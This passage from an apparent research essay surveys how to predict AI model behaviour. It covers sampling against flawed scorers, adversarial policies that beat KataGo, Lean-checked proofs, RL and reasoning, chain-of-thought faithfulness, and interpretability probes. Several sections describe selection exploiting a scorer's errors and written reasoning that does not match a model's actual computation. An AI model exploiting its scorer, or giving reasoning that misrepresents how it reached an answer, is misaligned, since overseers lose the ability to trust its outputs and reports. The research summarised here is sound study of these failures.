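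In at least one experiment, accuracy kept rising with more samples, within the range tested. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro draw 200 solutions to each problem and check them itself. On 15 problems from the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the number solved rose from one with a single attempt to eight. Choosing the most common answer instead solved four. On 140 reasoning puzzles, the number solved rose from 63 to 97. Each figure comes from one run, and 15 problems is a very small sample.

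They then looked only at problems whose pool contained at least one correct answer. On these, the checker chose correctly more often when the pool was larger. They had expected the opposite, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that might fool the checker. Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one whose argument is clear enough to check. The checking was also far more thorough than giving each solution a single score. The model rewrote each solution as a formal argument with lemmas, looked for errors up to 50 times, and compared the leading solutions in pairs.

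The two results are compatible because the effect of more sampling depends on which answers score highest as the pool grows. More sampling helps if those are mostly unusually clear correct solutions and hurts if they are mostly mistakes. A scorer's average accuracy isn't enough to predict which will happen.

### Attempts to prevent the decline

The simplest protection is to stop at the turning point. Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm, HedgeTune, that calculates this point from a sample of answers with both the scorer's ratings and the true ones. Its drawback is that someone has to supply the true ratings at least once. HedgeTune found the best n for the scorer with the deliberate flaw. They also trained small scorers on partly mislabelled data. An ordinary search over settings found a good stopping point in the runs where quality rose and then fell. In some runs the scorer was misleading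 from the start, and the best policy was to ignore it.

Huang and colleagues changed the selection rule instead. In best-of-n, a larger n also makes the selection more extreme, since an answer can become up to n times more likely than it was in the original model. Their method caps this increase at a fixed factor, however many samples there are. It picks an answer at random, with a probability that depends on how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold. They prove a lower bound on performance that does not drop as n grows.

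Best-of-n sampling keeps the answer that a scorer rates highest. With the weakest of four scorers and 8,192 answers per problem, it lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 5.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The new method prevented this loss but brought no clear gain. With the largest scorer, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method raised it by 12.4%. Using a better scorer made far more difference than using a better method, and many of the differences between methods were within the range of chance.

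In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. They trained the network only on GSM8K problems and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

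| Problems | Score alone | Familiarity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that are not all mathematical, relying on the score reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero. Familiarity alone worked best on both harder sets, so using the scorer there lowered accuracy. Part of the method's success may come from formatting. In one example that Yu and colleagues print, the scorer's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. In an example from a different problem, the combined score put a short, correct and properly formatted answer first, although the scorer alone had ranked it 976th. Familiarity would be a poor guide to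 a problem whose correct solution is unusual. The experiments used a single model with 3 billion parameters, so the results give little indication of how much the method would help larger models.

### A blind spot in Go programs

Board games provide a harder test, because an opponent can search for positions that the evaluator misjudges. Before each move, a Go program such as KataGo looks ahead through possible continuations, rather than sampling whole answers, and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning in the positions it reaches. KataGo is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games.

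Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. In its most effective attack, it leads KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo reacts too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat Go programs.

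More search helped, but not very efficiently. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, the attacker won 97% of games, and when it examined ten million, the attacker still won 72%. Search corrects the network's error only if it reaches a position where the danger is obvious. Until then, it relies on the same faulty estimates both to judge positions and to choose which moves to examine further.

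*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested three defences. One trained the program on hand-made examples of the ring position, another alternated between training attackers and retraining the program against them, and the third used a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring attack. The programs had learned to handle the examples without learning the general rule about surrounded rings.

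KataGo's record against ordinary opponents contained no sign of any of this, even though it was about as long and as good as a behavioural record can be. Knowing how the program works would have helped people decide where to look, though it would not have revealed the ring position itself. A program that evaluates positions with a learned network can be expected to misjudge some of them, and an opponent that searches for those positions may find them.

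### When the check is perfect

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Stroebl and colleagues treat these checkers as having no false positives. If a checker wrongly rejects a good proof, perhaps because it runs out of time, the model only has to generate another sample. Without false positives, resampling also no longer has a limit on weak models' accuracy, and an accepted proof establishes the stated theorem regardless of how many attempts the model made.

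The largest example so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question of whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that it can break down, along with a version in Lean. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

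Lean guarantees only the theorem as written, so people still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what they meant. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) notes that this proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force. Anyone who applied it to a fluid with no such force would be relying on a claim Lean had not checked.

Subject to that condition, the theorem is true however the agents found it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported some controversy over the result. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. This dispute is about the route, so its outcome can't make the proof invalid, but it matters for predicting what the system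 will do next. If the central idea came from outside, the success is weaker evidence that the system can find such ideas unaided.

The proof does show that the system is very good at some part of mathematics, because blind guessing would not have found it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A model that writes a valid proof of that length even once in a million tries must be using a great deal of mathematical structure.

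A proof that passes a check shows little about how far to trust one unchecked answer. Two systems could each make 10,000 independent attempts at a proof, with one right 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Each is practically certain to produce at least one valid proof, which the proof checker Lean will identify, so the published results would look the same. Without Lean, the first system would usually give its user a correct proof and the second almost never would. The size of the search doesn't show which one OpenAI's system resembles, because its ten thousand agents may have divided the work and built on one another's partial results instead of making independent attempts.

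Suppose a mathematician asks the system which of two research programmes she should spend the next ten years on. As with the two treaties discussed earlier, no checker can filter the answers. In deciding whether to trust the system's answer, she would learn more from the rejected attempts than from the accepted proof. If the agents had rated their own proofs before Lean checked them, and the ratings had usually matched Lean's results, she would have some reason to take the system's confidence seriously, but not if they had rated thousands of failed proofs just as highly.

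## Whether written reasoning generalizes better than sampling many guesses

A single chain of thought can also contain rejected attempts, because the model often tries an approach, runs into a problem and starts again. Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* quotes DeepSeek's report on R1, an early open reasoning model, which describes the model revisiting its earlier steps and exploring alternatives without being programmed to. A long chain of thought may therefore be a search carried out in writing, and reasoning and guessing differ less than they appeared to in systems A and B.

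### Starting again with and without memory

Within one chain of thought, a later attempt can use what went wrong in an earlier one, which independent samples can't do. Suppose a lock has three dials with ten digits each, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. Someone who guesses whole combinations at random needs 1,000 tries on average, while someone who turns one dial at a time and listens for the click needs at most 30. Listening wouldn't help if the dials didn't click, and likewise a model that can't tell a good step from a bad one gains little by starting again and may abandon a correct solution.

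*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before reinforcement learning (the "base model") and after it. The training rewarded correct final answers. It raised single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3% and doubled the length of the answers. Uses of the word "Wait", which usually introduces a recheck, rose from 0.3 to 5.7 per answer.

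Inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, so more frequent rechecking did not explain the improvement. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. In a sample of successful answers, only about 2% of the substituted tokens were words like "Wait", and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

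### Whether training adds solutions or finds them sooner

The base model might have found the same solutions if sampled often enough. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems by comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

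An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Chance per sample on problem A | Chance per sample on problem B | Average solved with 1 sample | Average solved with 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already earns a reward. Here the model comes to solve A reliably but loses its rare solution to B. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. By contrast, a student model distilled from R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at both small and large k.

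Two later studies found the same overlap. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school arithmetic problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the trained model no longer led at k = 256, solving 61.4% of the problems while the base model solved 61.6%.

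Getting the full benefit of a high pass@k requires a perfect verifier. Without one, the trained model is the better choice, because the base model was right on only 23.5% of samples for those 29 problems. If Yue and colleagues are right, we could sample the base model many times to predict roughly which problems training could make reliable, and the trained model would still fail on problems the base model never solves.

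### Choosing samples by the model's own confidence

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for a way to get a base model's better answers without any checker or further training. If the model would write a complete answer x with probability p(x), they sample it with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α, with α = 4,

which makes likely answers much likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

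Lowering the temperature has a similar aim but works one token at a time, so it can give different results. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning leads to one complete answer, with probability 0.4, and the second leads to two, with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks between the beginnings in proportion to 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it picks the first 16% of the time. Karan and Du's method uses 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ instead, and picks the first 61% of the time because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

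Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible answer, so the method approximates them. It picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or discards the new version depending largely on how probable the old and new versions are under the model. Repeating this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once. Karan and Du compared the results with those of models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

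| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The reinforcement learning didn't include programming, so the second row is some evidence that sampling can generalize better than trained reasoning. The much larger gap in the third row is misleading because reinforcement learning made that model worse than it was before. In the first row, about three quarters of the method's gain came from lowering the temperature, which takes much less compute than the full method.

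Zhang and colleagues found no consistent improvement from the method on harder problems, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for always taking the model's top token. It also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in endless repetition. A model's confidence seems to be a reasonable guide on problems it often solves but a poor one on problems it rarely solves, where a guide would be most useful.

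### Lucky guesses

Pass@k becomes a worse measure of reasoning as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed randomly in that range would get about 64% of the problems right within 1,024 tries.

To address this, Yue and colleagues manually checked the written reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. On school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The base models were evidently doing more than guessing, but the check covered very few problems.

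Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied the stricter standard on a larger scale. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics questions, perhaps because the training problems were all mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

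Wen and colleagues used a language model with only 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. It could still have rated the trained model's solutions more highly for their tidier style, which would exaggerate the gap.

### Training that goes beyond the base model

The decline at large k may also come from how long developers train and on which problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance per sample is probably around 1/8, so at least one of 256 samples would almost certainly be right. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries on other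 problems. In their run, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 samples became solvable during training, while more stopped being solvable. Part of this change must be chance, because a model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each sample will fail all 256 times in 37% of cases. Their other experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems where none of the eight answers was right, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

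Researchers can't easily tell what is new to a model trained on much of the internet. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training very small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

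Reinforcement learning can work even where the base model never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned the mechanics of an old computer game into puzzles in a new programming language. On one family of these puzzles, Qwen3-4B solved none in 128 samples, so rewarding only complete solutions would have given it no reward to learn from. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then accuracy rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

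So the claim that reinforcement learning never adds abilities is too strong, though it may hold for much ordinary training on familiar mathematics. The new abilities also have limits. Sun and colleagues trained models to write simulations of bouncing balls, and the models did well on harder versions and on combinations of skills they had practised separately, but poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. Anyone predicting how such a model will do on a new problem should therefore consider how far the problem is from its training, and can't judge that from the length or fluency of the model's reasoning.

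### Whether answers depend on the written steps

A chain of thought would be a good basis for prediction if the model's answers followed from it. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied a related question in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the ConceptARC puzzles, coloured grids that each illustrate a simple idea. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state in words the rule it had used. The researchers classified these rules by hand, along with rules written by people, to separate correct grids with good rules from those with bad ones.

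The models did well on the grids, but Quanta Magazine reports that they could do so by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". If a model writes out a shortcut such as "return the first number", a reader can predict where it is likely to fail. However, the models wrote their rules as part of the answer, and the rule a model writes may not be the one it follows. To test whether it is, researchers would need new grids on which the written rule and the intended one give different results.

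According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did not get worse at a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, who worked on the dots study, concludes that a chain of thought need not be "meaningful in any sense".

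These results show what can happen in particular models on particular tasks, not that the text never matters. It clearly mattered in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where changing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled accuracy. But text can affect an answer without explaining it. For example, Zhang and colleagues also found that starting an answer with "Alright" raises a model's accuracy, though this reveals nothing about how the model solves the problem.

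A study from Northeastern University and Berkeley measured how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's answer. In leading open models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps hardly hurt performance. Some of these steps may be checks that found no errors, which weakens the study as evidence against the reasoning. If a model adds up a column of numbers twice, removing either addition leaves the answer unchanged, but the second would have mattered if the first had gone wrong.

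### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati thinks these models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account, writing intermediate text makes a model more likely to produce something resembling a worked solution from its training data, much as mumbling a few words might jog a person's memory. The meaning of the intermediate text matters little as long as it helps the model retrieve something useful.

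Bubeck's account is almost the opposite. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and he says "the model is reasoning like a human would", without a proof checker. He told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The company has not published raw chains of thought since 2024, so outsiders can't compare the steps with the proof.

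The model can't have retrieved the whole solution, because nobody had solved the problem. Kambhampati could still say that it retrieved familiar steps and joined them in a new order, but mathematicians often do that too. Retrieving steps and learning a method would lead to different predictions about generalization. A model that retrieves steps should do best where the training data contain many similar solutions and get worse as problems become less similar, even if the same method would still solve them. A model that has learned the method should keep solving problems further from the training data.

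### Apple's puzzles

Puzzles that come in many sizes are a natural way to test this, because the method stays the same as they grow. In 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" once such puzzles became complex enough. Linzen's lab published similar results. Kambhampati attributes these failures to each model's "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps it can follow, which depends on its training. He thinks newer models can follow more steps, though the improvement is uneven.

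A collapse doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the method. One of Apple's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model has learned the method perfectly but makes an error on one move in 1,000 and never corrects it.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
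| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

This model's accuracy would collapse too. The reason matters for predicting the model's behaviour, even if it doesn't matter to a user who needs twelve disks moved correctly. Checking each move can catch occasional slips, but it can't supply a missing method. Accuracy data can also help distinguish the two causes. If the model slips at a constant rate, the logarithm of its accuracy falls in proportion to the number of moves, whereas a model that has run out of familiar examples should start making many more mistakes per move beyond some puzzle size.

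Bubeck calls the Apple results "wrong". He attributes them to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. A retest that only showed newer models succeeding at the original sizes would not settle much, because Kambhampati expects that too. It would have to increase the size until the new models also failed, then examine how the errors were distributed.

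### What happens when a model skips the steps

A model that learns to leave out its written steps should lose little if they are mostly filler, but Interconnects gives a reason to expect a larger loss. A chain of thought lets a model work through a problem in small pieces and store intermediate results in the text. Interconnects therefore predicted in early 2025 that reasoning models would do well far outside mathematics and code. Its early evidence was largely benchmarks and rankings, such as R1's top place on a creative-writing leaderboard, which other parts of R1's training could also explain.

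In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with small transformers. One task was to keep a running total that starts again from zero at some number n. With n = 3, the inputs 2, 1, 2, 2 give the totals 2, 0, 2, 1. The researchers trained some networks to write down every running total and others to give only the final one. They trained a third group to write down every total, then gradually removed the written steps during further training until the networks answered immediately. They call this gradual removal internalization.

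Networks trained only on final answers failed to learn the task. Those that wrote every step succeeded on new sequences, including out-of-distribution ones whose inputs tended to add up to unusual totals. Internalized networks often did as well on new sequences of the familiar kind, but succeeded far less often on the out-of-distribution ones. In the two runs that the researchers plot step by step, accuracy on out-of-distribution sequences fell as more of the written steps disappeared.

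Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that a network that answers without writing its steps has to replace a simple operation with a harder one. When n = 3, a network that writes its steps only ever adds two numbers from 0 to 2, so it needs to learn just nine cases and can reuse them for any sequence. A network that answers at once has to combine many inputs. If it adds 25 random inputs and then finds the remainder, about 96% of its training examples will have sums between 17 and 33. A sequence of mostly 2s has a sum near 50, which almost never appears in training.

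Here the longer route generalized better. Knowing the route would also have improved a forecast, because networks that scored equally well on familiar sequences performed differently on unusual ones, depending on whether they wrote down their steps. Skipping steps isn't always harmful, however. For the related task of working out whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones, the same researchers proved that a simplified network can internalize its steps and still be right on every possible input. They think the results differ mainly because the proof fixes in advance the part of the network that carries out the basic operation, while the network in the experiments had to relearn it.

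Developers have good reason to train models to give short answers, since every written token costs money. The results for these tiny networks may not carry over to large language models. But a developer who removes written steps and tests only on familiar questions would miss this kind of loss.

### From thousands of programs to ARC-AGI-3

In 2024, strong results on the ARC puzzles required heavy sampling. Greenblatt's method sampled thousands of programs for each puzzle, and OpenAI's o3 drew 1,024 samples per puzzle in its most expensive run. An observer could reasonably have concluded that language models could solve such puzzles only by brute force and would struggle with any version where brute force was impractical.

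The ARC Prize Foundation released a version of that sort, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It replaces worked examples with interactive environments whose rules a player has to discover by acting. People could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

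Greenblatt's procedure would not work here, because there are no worked examples to test thousands of finished programs against. A player has to learn from the result of each move. The scores are therefore better evidence than the 2024 results that a model can work out an unfamiliar rule. They don't show how many possibilities the model considered in its chain of thought before each move, which could be very many. The gap of about 30 points between the setups also shows that the procedure around the model still matters a lot, so the 100% is a poor guide to how the model will perform in a standard setup.

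### A counterexample that brute force would probably have missed

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that current AI has "artificial general cleverness" rather than general intelligence. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* explains that he means an ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on training data. Such methods can succeed at many tasks, especially when strict tests remove the wrong results. Cleverness and intelligence go together in people, but Tao thinks they don't in AI.

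In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell" before checking the details. A good argument shows why its conclusion holds and which steps matter most, so readers can better see where else it might apply. Language models learn to write text that looks like good proofs, so a convincing appearance is weaker evidence when a model wrote the argument. Klowden and Tao also wrote that AI working alone could not yet resolve deep conjectures, but that stopped being true within months.

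By July 2026, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. It says that another function of the same kind can undo such a function if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

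A quick and reliable check is ideal for sampling and selection, but on Tao's judgement the check can't be the main reason for the success. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, whatever proposed the candidates must have been far better than chance. This is consistent with his earlier description, because cleverness in his sense could include a well-guided search.

It is harder to judge how well the same approach would do on another conjecture, because a counterexample is only a formula and does not show how anyone found it. A written account of the idea behind it could help, even if the account did not match what happened inside the model. If mathematicians could use the account to construct a different counterexample, they would know that the written method works beyond the first case, but not whether the model would use it on the next problem.

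## Whether looking inside a model predicts its behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can look for a model's method inside the network to find out whether it will use the same method on its next problem. Geiger and colleagues point out that people who study artificial networks, unlike neuroscientists, can record and change any part of the system, limited only by computing power. If this access helps with prediction, someone who has it should predict a model's behaviour on new inputs better than someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. Several experiments have tested this, with conflicting results.

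### Checking whether a model still uses its method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, questions such as whether an item priced at $7 costs between $5 and $9. It answered 96% correctly. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't affect the comparison, accuracy fell to 91%. They wanted to identify the wrong answers by looking inside the model.

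They started from a simple causal model of the task that earlier research had proposed. In this model, the network checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and outputs "yes" only if both checks succeed.

They then looked for the place where the network stores the result of each check, by swapping activations between questions. (Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.) Suppose the model correctly says that $7 is not between $12 and $19, because the lower check fails, and that $10 is between $8 and $12. If some part of its activity carries the result of the lower check, copying that part from the second question into the first should change the first answer to yes. An automatic search looked for directions in the activity where swaps have the predicted effect. If the rows of a matrix A are these directions, the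 swap is

new activity = base activity + AᵀA (source activity − base activity),

which leaves everything outside the chosen directions as it was. The lower check turned up in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

The last step, counterfactual simulation, tests a new question. Suppose the model answers that 10 lira is between 8 and 12 lira. Huang and colleagues copy the lower check from this question into many dollar questions that the model answered correctly, including the one about $7, and count how often the resulting answer matches the causal model's prediction. They do the same with the upper check. If the answers nearly always match, the model has probably processed the lira question in its usual way and answered it correctly. The predictions can be based on the model's own answer to the lira question,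 so the test doesn't require the correct one. However, it could miss a mistake that leaves a normal-looking result, such as a misread digit.

They also tried value probing, which needs less computation. They trained a simple classifier on ordinary questions to predict a check's result from the activity along the same directions, then used its confidence on the new question as the score. This confidence should be low when the activity lies between the usual patterns or far from all of them.

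They measured each method by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor would get 1.

| Predictor | Dollar questions | Lira questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Classifier trained on right and wrong answers, reading the located checks | 0.955 | 0.693 |
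| The model's confidence in the first words of its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier trained on right and wrong answers, reading the end of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |

The two classifiers that did best on dollar questions did much worse on lira questions. A predictor has to generalize too, and testing only on familiar questions would have led to a bad choice of classifier. Looking in the right place did not ensure that a classifier would generalize, since one of these two read the located checks.

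The other four tasks were finding the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, naming the country a city is in, answering MMLU exam questions, and obeying an instruction to show no knowledge of Harry Potter. The five tasks had ten shifts in total, such as typing errors, reworded questions and Chinese names. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on eight of the ten, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'.

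Its advantage depended on how much the shift lowered the model's accuracy. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city in a different country. The model normally got 90% of city questions right.

| Country of both examples | Model's accuracy | AUC-ROC of confidence | AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
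| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With Vietnamese examples, the model's confidence predicted its behaviour as well as counterfactual simulation did and took far less computation, since counterfactual simulation has to run the model again for every swap. With examples from Suriname, counterfactual simulation remained a better predictor than the model's confidence, which had become unreliable.

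This is good evidence that internal computation can provide information that outputs don't, but the method works only if researchers know roughly how the model does the task. MMLU covers subjects from algebra to international law, and the only procedure they could assume the model used for all of them was some way of picking one of several options. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's confidence.

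The method also uses the model's activity on the new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer only once a question with a lira sign arrives. A developer could not have used it to predict that lira signs would cause trouble.

### Forecasting a rule from familiar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs using only its activity on familiar ones. They trained 270 very small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also close one that is already open. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting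 rule, because it has two brackets of each kind but the third bracket has no open bracket to close.

All 270 models correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the rest were in between.

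Eighteen models instead accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it accepts half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, even a complete account of how these models handle familiar strings might not include the rule they use on unfamiliar ones.

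To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. In some models, a head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest, consistently giving more attention to one group than the other. A model needs this information to follow the nesting rule, but not to just count brackets. Of the two- and three-layer models with a head that made this distinction on familiar strings, 96% went on to reject most badly nested strings.

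The absence of such a head was a weaker predictor, because about a third of the models that rejected most of the badly nested strings didn't have one. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) explains how this can happen. It shows that a transformer can handle nested brackets while spreading its attention almost evenly, and that trained models often lack the pattern researchers expect.

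Li and colleagues then fitted three predictors on some models and tested them on others. The first used the presence of the head. The second used five simple attention statistics defined without reference to the nesting rule. The third used only the model's depth, width and weight decay strength, and nothing measured inside the model. The table gives the AUC-ROC for predicting which models follow the nesting rule.

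| Predictor | Models with familiar settings | Models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has records of similar models would therefore do better to look up the settings than to examine the model's internals. The internal evidence was useful when the settings were new, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a new large model. But the predictors that needed fitting were fitted on 240 models whose behaviour on unusual strings was already known, and nobody has that many frontier models to use. The plain statistics also predicted as well as the head did, so the forecast didn't depend on understanding what the head was doing.

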